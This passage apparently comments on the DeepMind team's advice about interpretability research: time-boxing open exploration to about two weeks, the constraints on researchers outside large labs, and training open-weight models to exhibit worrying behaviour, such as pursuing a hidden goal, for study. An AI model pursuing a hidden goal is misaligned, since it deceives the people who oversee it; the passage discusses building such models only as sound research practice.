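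The DeepMind team accepts that undirected research sometimes leads to important discoveries and that some researchers should keep doing it, but thinks curiosity already draws more people to it than is useful. The team suggests exploring freely for a set period, ideally about two weeks, and then looking for a concrete test of the findings. This seems a sensible way to avoid wasting months, though a two-week limit would have ended the study of curve detectors in InceptionV1 long before it was finished.

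Researchers outside the large companies can follow only part of this advice. The DeepMind team points out that simple methods need less computing, which should help these researchers. But it attributes some of the success of Anthropic's team to being among the first to study new frontier models and to having private records of how those models were trained.

Outsiders can instead train an open-weight model to show a worrying behaviour, such as pursuing a hidden goal, and then study that model. The DeepMind team supports doing this for specific behaviours, but warns that such models, like GPT-2 small, can have quirks that may not generalise.
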